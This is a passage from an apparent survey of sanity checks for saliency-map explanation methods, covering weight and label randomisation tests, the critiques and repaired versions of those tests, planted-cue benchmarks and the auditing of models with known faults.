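A two-pixel patch shows how this works. Let the patch be $y = (1, 0)$ and the network have eight filters, two copies each of $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. In each pair, one copy has an output weight of $+1$ and the other has $-1$. A filter is active if its product with the patch is positive, so only the copies of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are active. The gradient is the sum of the active filters, each multiplied by its output weight, so the copies cancel to leave $(0, 0)$. Guided Backpropagation discards the copies with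 negative output weights, and the remaining two add up to $(2, 0)$, the patch at twice the brightness. For the patch $(0, 1)$, the result is $(0, 2)$. The map reproduces the image even though the filters contain no information about any training data.

Random filters behave in the same way on average. They point in all directions, but only those that point towards the patch are active, so the average over active filters points towards the patch as well. If the entries of a filter $w$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, then

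$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w \cdot \mathbf{1}[w^{\top} y > 0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The plain gradient multiplies each active filter by an output weight that is negative as often as positive, so the average cancels out and only noise remains.

Nie and colleagues proved that in a network with one layer of enough random convolutional filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately recovers the input image whichever class the user asks about, while the gradient turns into random noise. The number of filters required is modest because each one covers only a small patch. For 3-by-3 filters on a colour image, they estimated that about a thousand at most would bring the error below 0.1. Extra layers barely change the result. The proof covers only random weights, but they also tested a trained network, VGG-16, on a photograph of a tabby cat. The Guided Backpropagation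 map hardly changed when they asked about other, randomly chosen classes.

Techniques that multiply by the input keep the image visible more directly. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this without any network. They multiplied an image separately by two random vectors, and the structure of the image dominated both products, especially when much of the image was black. The problem extends beyond the two techniques in the table. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. A common version, $\epsilon$-LRP, is equivalent to input times gradient on ReLU networks without bias terms.

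### The test in 2026

Papers that propose a new explanation technique still run the test in its original form, often in an appendix. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it for the purpose that Adebayo and colleagues intended. Its technique looks for pixels that are sufficient to preserve the model's output, and the resulting maps can resemble an edge detector's. To check whether the technique was only detecting edges, the experimenters randomised every weight and recomputed the maps for 100 ImageNet photographs. The average correlation between old and new maps was 0.278, and the regions they highlighted shared about 4% of the total area that either map covered. An edge detector's maps would not have changed, so their correlation would have been 1 and their overlap 100%.

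A method can also pass this test almost automatically. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) built an image classifier whose score for each class is the exact sum of terms for an object's parts, such as those of a bird, and for pairs of parts. These terms are the explanation. When they randomised the stored examples that define each class, and then the fine-tuned layers too, the rank correlation between old and new explanations fell to zero and accuracy fell to near chance. Because the terms add up to the class score, it would have been surprising if they had kept their order when the score became useless.

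Researchers now choose the similarity measure more carefully, and their results show how much depends on it. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports several measures for each technique, on 28 inputs. These measures gave conflicting results for the paper's own maps after full randomisation. Cosine similarity with the original maps was 0.963, which would suggest a clear failure, but rank correlation was −0.163 and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two maps treated as vectors, and smooth maps with only positive scores point in similar directions. For example, the maps $(10, 11)$ and $(11, 10)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although they rank the two features in opposite orders.

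Rank correlation can mislead in the other direction, as it did with MNIST. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) explains the predictions of a graph-based model of the Earth system. Each prediction draws on a small neighbourhood, so most inputs score almost zero with or without trained weights. To avoid a misleading rank correlation, the paper uses Pearson's correlation instead, and by that measure both Integrated Gradients and input times gradient passed.

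The failures of 2018 also recur on newer networks. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the cascade on two convolutional networks and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On the transformer, the paper's own basic technique, a form of LRP, kept a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value after full randomisation, the highest of any technique tested. On VGG-16, $\epsilon$-LRP kept 0.341. The paper also examines the calculation behind the maps, treating the backward pass as a set of weighted routes from the output to the pixels. The distribution of routes changed drastically as soon as the first layer was randomised, even when the map stayed similar. So the calculation does depend on the learned weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the software adds up all the routes that end at the same pixel. This helps to locate the fault,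 but the technique still fails for someone who sees only the map.

Some versions of the test are much weaker than the full cascade. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, randomised only the last three layers of VGG-16. The older Deconvolution technique, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, kept a rank correlation of 0.999, and one of their new techniques, SplitLRP, stayed at about 1.00. Input times gradient fell to 0.082. They report SplitLRP's failure, but say that their other new techniques, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, changed more than every baseline, particularly in rank correlation and SSIM. Their numbers support this only for SSIM. The lowest rank correlation for these two techniques was 0.096, slightly higher than that of input times gradient, and their HOG scores were well above those of most baselines. Zimmermann and Loho acknowledge that *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based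 Sanity Checks* had criticised this kind of test four years earlier, and they use the test only as a "complementary diagnostic tool".

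## Objections to weight randomisation and the repaired versions

Guided Backpropagation did badly when Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights, but it does well in removal tests, which delete the features that a map ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. Binder, Weber and colleagues examined this conflict in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, running both kinds of test on three image networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the removal test, they replaced the 30 regions that each map scored highest with blurred patches, one after another. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. When they randomised the weights, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worse than the gradient-based techniques.

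The two tests cannot both be ranking the techniques by faithfulness. Binder and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to flaws in weight randomisation. They argue that its similarity measures favour noisy maps, and that randomising a network from the output down leaves so much of it intact that a faithful map should change only partly.

### Noisy maps get better scores

In the weight test, lower similarity between the old and new maps counts as better. SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by a term that contains the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the two maps within a small window. The brightness term is never larger than 1. If the covariance is not negative, SSIM is therefore lowest when the covariance is zero, and its value is then at most

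$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, the usual constant is $c_2 = 0.0009$. If each map has a variance of 0.05, the limit is about 0.009, close to a perfect result. Any technique that outputs new random noise each time reaches this limit. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and the mean squared difference between maps, so switching to either measure does not help.

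Some techniques produce noisier maps than others. Suppose the maps a technique produces before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.6, and someone adds independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map itself. The covariance stays the same while each variance doubles, so the correlation falls to 0.3. The technique now looks more sensitive to the weights, although its maps contain less information.

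Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy in this way because each ReLU that switches on or off changes the gradient abruptly, so neighbouring pixels can get very different scores. Input times gradient has the same noise, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad have less of it because they average many gradients. In the experiments by Binder and colleagues, the squared difference for both the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2, the value for two unrelated maps with a mean of zero. A score near 2 could mean that the technique is faithful or that it is noisy, because an excellent technique would also produce unrelated maps for a trained and a random network.

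The published version of the paper adds a warning that a developer who adjusts a technique's settings to improve its randomisation score may end up selecting a noisier technique.

### Why a faithful map should change only in part

The other argument concerns the cascade. Partway through, the network consists of trained lower layers $\phi$ and random upper layers $g$, so its output is $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not respond to part of the image, $g$ receives no information about that part, whatever its weights. A faithful map should therefore give that part a score near zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more similar.

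Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomised the rest five times and computed LRP maps for three photographs. The outline of a fish and the edge of a golf hole stayed prominent throughout, while the surface of a lake, an area of grass and a person's skin stayed unimportant. A map computed from the layer 12 activations alone had much the same pattern, which supports the claim that the trained lower layers produced it.

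What the lower layers do respond to also tends to keep its importance. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives $n_L$ strong activations and $n_S$ weak ones, and every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. The new weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the strong activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the weak ones contribute at least as much is no more than

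$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With $K = 10$, this is about 3% when there are equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and still only about 9% when there are nine times as many weak ones. Random weights change the unit's output, but the regions that activated the lower layers strongly usually still dominate it. In input times gradient, Shapley values and a common form of LRP, an input that makes a larger positive contribution to a unit also gets at least as large a score, so these regions should stay bright in the map. The plain gradient lacks this property because at each unit it uses only the weight, not the activation. Its map can therefore change more under randomisation, but this does not make it more faithful.

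The theorem covers a single unit, and the evidence that the effect extends through a whole network is experimental. Binder and colleagues measured activations in trained copies of their three networks and found that the probabilities were also mostly small.

Skip connections preserve even more. Networks such as ResNet copy a layer's activations past the next few layers and add them back in, so that randomising one of the bypassed layers affects only part of the signal. If $A$ is the part that depends on the random weights $\theta_R$ and $B$ is the part that goes around them, the output is approximately

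$$f(x) \approx A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$$

Randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 left its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes clearly correlated with the original scores and barely changed the LRP map for the correct class. Binder and colleagues divided the map into two parts. The part that passed through the random weights had changed greatly, but the larger part, which came through the skip connection, had not. Because the network had changed only a little, a map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

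This last argument is strongest for independent randomisation, where the experimenter randomises one inner layer and leaves the others alone. It is weaker for a cascade, which begins with the output layer, because randomising that layer alone reduces accuracy to chance. The network may still detect a fish, but nothing links the fish to the class "tench" any longer, and a map meant to explain the score for "tench" should reflect that loss.

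Trained lower layers also do not explain the result at the end of the cascade, when every layer has been randomised. Guided Backpropagation still reproduces the image at that point, as the X-ray example and Nie and colleagues' proof showed. The objection explains a curve that falls slowly, but a curve that never falls still counts against the technique.

Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They would keep weight randomisation as a yes-or-no check, but they object to using the similarity score to rank techniques that pass. They prefer removal tests because these are run on the trained model that people will use, whereas a half-random network has no practical role. They acknowledge that removal tests are imperfect, because a partly blurred photograph is an implausible input and different ways of altering it give different results.

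They suggest comparing only the parts of the image that the trained lower layers respond to, and excluding whatever passes through skip connections. Both refinements would have to be worked out separately for each architecture, whereas much of the original test's appeal was that it could be run on any network.

### When the task decides the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the 2018 failures may come from the datasets. An MNIST image contains only a single digit. A trained network should respond to that digit, and a random network that preserves the image reasonably well will too, so the two networks' maps could be similar and both be correct. ImageNet has a milder form of the same problem because many of its photographs show one centred object.

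They describe this as confounding. The task determines both the trained model and the images used to test it, so they propose averaging the effect of training over several tasks. If $f_t$ is a model trained on task $t$ and $f_0$ is a random model, the quantity of interest for an image $x$ is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[E(f_t, x) - E(f_0, x)\big]\,P(t \mid x)$$

The 2018 experiments in effect used only the ordinary tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained model should rely on something that a random model would not single out, and compared the plain gradient with Guided Backpropagation.

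In one task, half of the MNIST digits, chosen at random, had their bottom half deleted, and a network was trained to recognise which images were incomplete. Guided Backpropagation maps from this network differed clearly from those of a random network, even on intact digits. In another experiment, some images contained a rectangle or an empty circle as well as a digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Both techniques highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

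The third experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photograph in each pair came from five classes that determined the label, and the other from five irrelevant classes. The order was random, so a map could not succeed by always highlighting the same side. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy after fine-tuning. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network and from one without fine-tuning highlighted both photographs. Guided Backpropagation and the gradient both passed the test.

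These results rule out the strongest reading of the 2018 failure, that Guided Backpropagation maps never depend on what a network has learned. They are less damaging to the original experiments, because Adebayo and colleagues changed the weights and kept the image the same, so nothing confounded their comparison for the task they used. The new experiments show that the result does not generalise to every task. A developer with an ordinary ImageNet classifier still faces the conditions under which Guided Backpropagation failed, and success on specially built image pairs would give them little reason to trust it. The new evidence also consists of example pictures that readers have to judge by eye.

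Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but think this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between popular techniques. They suggest using tasks designed to show which technique works best for a given purpose.

### Images, text and the input multiplier

The kind of data also matters. The input multiplier in Integrated Gradients contains no weights. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascading randomisation with and without this multiplier to measure how much of the similarity between saliency maps before and after randomisation comes from it.

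On an Inception image network, removing the multiplier reduced the SSIM between maps from before and after randomisation by almost half. From the third randomised layer on, maps made without the multiplier looked random, while those made with it still showed the structure of the photograph. Other techniques that use the same kind of multiplier also became sensitive to the weights once it was removed. Guided Backpropagation, which has no such multiplier, remained insensitive to them.

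For text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT, a language model, which they had fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Here Integrated Gradients passed with or without the multiplier, and the median cosine similarity between old and new explanations was close to zero. The difference comes from how a word gets its score. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the technique calculates a score for every number and adds them up. If $e_j$ is the word's $j$-th number, measured from the baseline, and $s_j$ is the average gradient for it, then the word's score is

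$$\sum_j e_j s_j$$

A bright pixel tends to get a large score even from a random gradient. In a word's score, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, and embeddings have no visible outline that could appear in the explanation.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that explanations of text models are more sensitive to randomisation than explanations of image models. Their numerical evidence for this is weaker than their visual evidence, because the main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also calculated rank correlation for both, and its median was close to zero in both cases, with or without the multiplier, so the image explanations passed by that measure too. The samples were small, at first one input and then ten.

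They recommend that users look at explanations both with and without the multiplier. The drawback of dropping it altogether is that the scores of Integrated Gradients no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

### Smooth MPRT

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the original test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT), by proposing two new versions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

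Smooth MPRT deals with noise by averaging it away before the comparison. The experimenter makes $N$ copies of the input, adds different random noise $\eta_i$ to each, and averages the resulting maps. If $f_k$ is the network after $k$ steps of randomisation, the score is

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N E(f, x + \eta_i),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N E(f_k, x + \eta_i)\right)$$

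As before, a low score is good. Hedström and colleagues recommend using 50 copies because they found that results changed little beyond that number. They also scale maps differently, following Binder and colleagues in dividing each map by the square root of its average squared score. The 2018 study scaled each map by its extreme values, so a single unusual pixel could affect the whole comparison.

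They also reversed the cascade, starting at the input. This randomises the trained lower layers first, so the strong activations those layers produce cannot carry into the later steps. To isolate the effect of this change, they ran the original test in both directions on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both directions, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes, as soon as one layer was random. But every technique scored better when randomisation began at the input, and the differences between techniques shrank. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and a version of LRP, which had barely seemed to change in the original order, now changed much more.

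Binder and colleagues' argument predicts this. But both cascades end with a network that has no trained weights, so reversing the order can improve the curve without improving the maps at its end. The ranking of techniques also changed only slightly.

As expected, averaging over 50 noisy copies strongly raised the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad, which means that they did worse with some of their noise removed. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap between any two techniques fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise removed by this averaging accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

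Smooth MPRT requires many more map calculations, and it blurs the difference between the gradient and SmoothGrad, which already averages over noisy copies of the input. Hedström and colleagues also note that noise is part of a technique's output, so a test that removes it doesn't evaluate the maps users would see.

### Efficient MPRT

Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and checks whether complexity rises when all the weights are random. The experimenter sorts a map's scores into $B$ bins, finds the share $p_b$ of pixels in each bin, and calculates the entropy

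$$H(E) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. If $E$ is the original map and $E'$ is the map after full randomisation, the result is

$$q_{\text{eff}} = \frac{H(E') - H(E)}{H(E)}$$

Suppose that 90 of a map's 100 pixels fall into one bin and the other 10 into a second, giving an entropy of 0.33. If randomisation spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39. The score is this rise divided by the original entropy, or about 3.3. A higher score is considered better, on the reasoning that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be disorderly. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins.

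This version needs only two maps for each input and doesn't require choosing which layers to randomise first. The weight-seeded noise generator described earlier passes the original test perfectly but would score about 0 on this one, because its output is equally disordered before and after randomisation.

Efficient MPRT's bins ignore where the pixels are, so the test no longer checks whether the map still highlights the same places after randomisation, which was the original question. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel without changing the scores, the map would highlight different parts of the image, but Efficient MPRT would still give 0. A map could also keep the outline of a bird and still do well because its shades had become more varied.

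### What happened to the rankings

Hedström and colleagues compared ten techniques and a random control on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The rankings under MPRT differed considerably from those under Efficient MPRT, which placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the best-known result of 2018. No technique did best on every dataset and network. None of the maps from fully random networks was as disordered as random noise.

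The random control ranked lower under Efficient MPRT than under the original test, as it should. But in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or $\epsilon$-LRP ranked below the control by small margins, so the ranking is a poor basis for choosing a technique.

Hedström and colleagues tested whether the new versions were more reliable by making slight and severe changes to the inputs and the models. A reliable test should give nearly the same results after a slight change and different ones after a severe change. They scored reliability from 0 to 1 in 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of techniques. Efficient MPRT scored highest in nine, Smooth MPRT in seven and the original in none. But the averages were close, at 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs.

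The explanations from all ten techniques changed to some degree when the weights did, so Hedström and colleagues count all ten as passing the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues would keep. That version has no agreed threshold for how much an explanation must change. If any change is enough, the test will rule out an edge detector but hardly any technique in use. Requiring a large change means choosing a measure and a cut-off, which reopens the dispute about measures.

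The 2018 verdict is still in use. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 comparison of techniques lists Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution as having failed. The evidence from random networks still justifies a warning about Guided Backpropagation, because a map that reproduces the photograph is a poor guide to what a model has learned. It does not show that the gradient, which passed the test, is more faithful than Guided Backpropagation.

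### Choices that still decide the result in 2026

*qZACH-ViT*, a 2026 study of a small medical-image classifier, shows most clearly how much the result can depend on the similarity measure. The measures conflicted for the classifier's own maps after full randomisation, and also for the other techniques in the study. Chance would produce an overlap of about 0.10. The techniques include Attention Rollout, which traces how a transformer passes information between patches, and RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes.

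| Technique | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention Rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

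By cosine similarity, Integrated Gradients is the most sensitive to the weights, and RISE hardly changes. By overlap, RISE changes the most and Integrated Gradients is second from last. *qZACH-ViT* describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive technique under all of its measures, but the last two columns contradict this. Overlap is probably the most relevant of the three measures for a doctor who looks only at the brightest patches. The sample has only 28 images, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

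The choice of which layers to randomise is also unsettled. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) re-initialises ten layers chosen at random and keeps the trained weights in the rest. The study compares models of different sizes, and ten layers would be half of a 20-layer network but only a tenth of a 100-layer one. A map could therefore appear less sensitive in the larger network because a larger share of its layers kept their trained weights. The study's measure of change, 1 minus the absolute correlation, also treats a map with every sign reversed as unchanged.

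When Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, all 13 convolutional layers kept their trained weights. Binder and colleagues' argument therefore applies fully, and moderate similarity between the explanations before and after randomisation would be weak evidence against a technique.

Researchers also disagree about what a good curve looks like. Adebayo and colleagues treated slow change as a warning sign. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* treats a gradual loss of structure as favourable evidence that its technique's maps depend on several depths of the network. Both readings are reasonable, but unless the experimenter states in advance which curve to expect, a technique could pass with either a steep or a gentle curve.

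*GNN-VIEW*, the study of an Earth-system model, avoids some of these choices. It randomises all the weights at once, which removes the choice of which layers to keep, and repeats the procedure with five random seeds. It also compares the explanations from both the trained and the random model with the input, which directly checks for the fault that Kokhlikyan and colleagues traced to the multiplier. The maps' spatial patterns had almost no similarity to the input.

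## Data randomisation and planted cues

Experimenters can also control what a network learns by changing its training data. They can shuffle the labels so that the data contains no real relation between inputs and labels, or plant a known cue that the network can rely on, such as a watermark on every image of one class.

### Shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues introduced label randomisation in 2018, together with cascading weight randomisation. They permuted the training labels, so that one handwritten 0 might be labelled 7 and another 3, and trained a second network with the same architecture until it memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then computed saliency maps for the same test images with both networks and compared them by eye and by rank correlation.

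Data randomisation could, for example, mean randomly reassigning the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans and training a new model on them. If the explanations stayed the same, they could not have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

The experiments used small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

| Technique | Change in the maps after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
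| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Substantial |
| Grad-CAM | Clear: the highlighted area becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Visible, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |
| Integrated Gradients, input times gradient | Visible, mainly in the signs of the scores, but the digit's shape remains |

The paper's abstract describes some techniques as independent of the training data, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Guided Backpropagation's maps did change. The complaint is that they still looked plausible, so a person who saw only the second network's maps might have accepted them.

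It is also unclear how much a good map should change when the labels are randomised, because Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the weight test applies again. A network that memorises arbitrary labels still has to use the digit's pixels, so a faithful map would highlight them, as it would for a network trained on the true labels. MNIST's black backgrounds inflate rank correlations of absolute scores, as they did in the weight test.

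Unlike the cascade, label randomisation trains every layer of the second network, so nobody has to interpret a hybrid with trained lower layers and random upper ones. It might also catch a fault that weight randomisation would miss. A technique might respond to a network's edge and texture detectors but not to how the network combines them into classes. Randomising the weights would change its maps a great deal and hide this fault. If a network trained on shuffled labels developed similar detectors, the maps would stay much the same and reveal it.

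Data randomisation requires a second training run, on shuffled labels. Someone who has downloaded a model without its training data can't do this, but can still randomise the model's weights.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that both kinds of randomisation examine a different model from the one in use, so they do not directly assess an explanation of a real prediction. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. As with the weight test, the objection matters when the test is used to rank techniques, but not when it is used as a yes-or-no check.

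Arras and colleagues prefer to leave the model unchanged and give it a task in which the relevant part of the image is known. Their model answers questions about computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 coloured shapes. Only one shape is relevant to a question about that shape's colour, so a good map should change with the question even when the image stays the same. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 that may involve several. Yang and colleagues point out that the shapes cast shadows, which may also carry information but lie outside the area the benchmark counts as correct.

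### Planting a cue that the model must use

Planting a cue in the training data gives the experimenter more control, but a cue that merely matches the label doesn't show which features the model uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier test in which the background of each photograph perfectly matched its label, dog or bird. The test treated the background as the only correct thing to highlight, although a model trained on these photographs could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone or both. A map that highlighted the dog might therefore have been correct.

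Their remedy is to make everything except the cue less useful. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, chosen as four pairs that a network easily confuses. For each experiment with two species, they kept a photograph's original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. A model that looks only at the bird can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

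They next altered the photographs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to the positive ones. Any model whose expected accuracy is above $p^*$ must be using the alteration. Luck could push the measured accuracy above this limit, but the probability of getting a share $p$ or more of $N$ test images right is at most

$$\sum_{n = \lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1 - p^*)^{N-n}$$

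Setting $r = 0.5$ makes the original labels random, and $p^*$ is then 0.5. The test set had 200 photographs of two species, so the chance of a model reaching 95% accuracy without using the alteration is below 1 in $10^{43}$.

Zhou and colleagues used five alterations (blurring, changes in brightness, changes in hue, pixel noise and watermarks), each confined to part of the photograph. Their measure of success is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the altered region $F$:

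$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |E_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |E_i|}$$

For a nearly perfect model and $r = 0.5$, this share should be close to 1. The region has to include every place where an alteration could have appeared. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could label an image negative because the top is empty, so a map that highlights the empty strip would be correct.

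Researchers trained 100 networks, each with a random pair of similar species and a random alteration, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on these networks. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside altered regions that covered 40% of the image. A map of random noise would have scored 40%. No technique came close to 100% consistently, and the results varied with the type of alteration.

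The maps usually identified a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts the negative class unless it detects a watermark. LIME and similar techniques can hide an existing watermark, but they are unlikely to create one in an image that lacks it. A developer who inspects only negative predictions could therefore miss the reason for them.

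Other experiments varied one condition at a time. As a network's accuracy rises during training, its reliance on the alteration must rise too, but this increase was clear only in SHAP's maps of watermarked images. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones. This is a drawback because people can often see large artefacts without help and need explanations most for subtle ones.

In another 120 runs, Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1, which made the bird itself increasingly informative. Shapley values give a range for what the alteration should receive. Let $a(\cdot)$ be the accuracy available from a set of features, with $M$ for the altered region and $O$ for the rest of the image. The alteration's value is

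$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

Guessing gives $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$. For a perfect classifier, $a(M)$ and $a(M \cup O)$ are both 1, and $a(O)$ is at most $r$. Dividing the alteration's Shapley value by the total value of 0.5 shows that the alteration should receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit, which is all of it when $r = 0.5$ and at least half when $r = 1$. The share that SHAP assigned to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected. For other alterations it did not, although SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values.

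Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the test on text models. They assigned random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Their classifier averaged the words' internal representations using attention weights, and people often read these weights as an explanation. The classifier reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

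One possible reason is that the network processes the sentence before it assigns the weights, so the representation of a neighbouring word may already contain information about the article. The attention weights could then accurately reflect the last step of the calculation and still mislead someone who wants to know which words mattered.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one component selects some of the words and a classifier sees only those. With a single kind of article, these models selected the right words almost perfectly in all but one case. The researchers then made the articles in one half of each review informative and those in the other half irrelevant. The models sometimes selected irrelevant articles and left out informative ones, particularly when they learned to select words through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

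### Rules that combine several objects

Real models may combine several parts of an image. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF to test saliency methods on such models. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and has a black background with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter, a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4 pixels). The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ groups of images.

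Kim and colleagues labelled the groups according to one of seven rules and trained a network on them. Two of the rules involve a single object, such as "1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0". The other five involve more than one. For example, one gives 1 only if both boxes are present, and another bases the answer on the small box when the large box is present and on the letter when the large box is absent. They then tested the network on new images from every group. Near-perfect accuracy in each group shows that the network's answers follow the intended rule.

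They scored ten leading techniques, some in several versions, by the share of attribution that fell on the relevant objects. A share above 0.5 counted as a success.

| | Simple rules | Rules with several objects |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | Average above 0.5 | Average only just reaches 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | Average above 0.5 | Larger fall |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation | Average below 0.5 | Still low |

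DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, and DeepSHAP adapts this idea to estimate Shapley values. One version of DeepLIFT was the only technique to succeed in every group for both simple rules. For the other five rules, only one version of LRP succeeded in every group, and it did so for just one rule. In most groups, the irrelevant objects received more attribution than the relevant ones. Kim and colleagues also measured how well the brightest pixels overlapped with the relevant objects, and no technique reached 0.5 on any of the five rules.

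Adding irrelevant objects to an image made the maps worse even when the rule was simple. Integrated Gradients, one of the better techniques, highlighted almost every object under all seven rules. A developer who didn't know the rule could not have worked it out from these maps. For one image, the large box looked most important even though the network used only the letter.

The black background may partly explain why some techniques succeeded on the simple rules. If black pixels have the value 0, techniques that multiply by the input can highlight only the objects, whereas the gradient alone can also highlight the background. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every technique's worst result fell far below 0.5, even for simple rules.

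The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the 2018 weight and label tests, but in this test the gradient did badly and Grad-CAM succeeded only with simple rules. A map can therefore depend on what a network has learned and still highlight the wrong objects.

### Auditing models with known faults

Label randomisation doesn't specify how much two maps must differ for an explanation method to pass. Properly trained networks that start from different random weights also produce somewhat different maps, so a difference means little unless it is larger than this ordinary variation. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, accounted for this variation in their test. They trained 12 reference ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the same settings and different random seeds. They then collected 24 ResNet-50s with known peculiarities and checked whether explanations could be used to distinguish them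 from the references.

For an image $x$, let $z$ be the explanation from the suspect network and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the explanations from the $n = 12$ references. The anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

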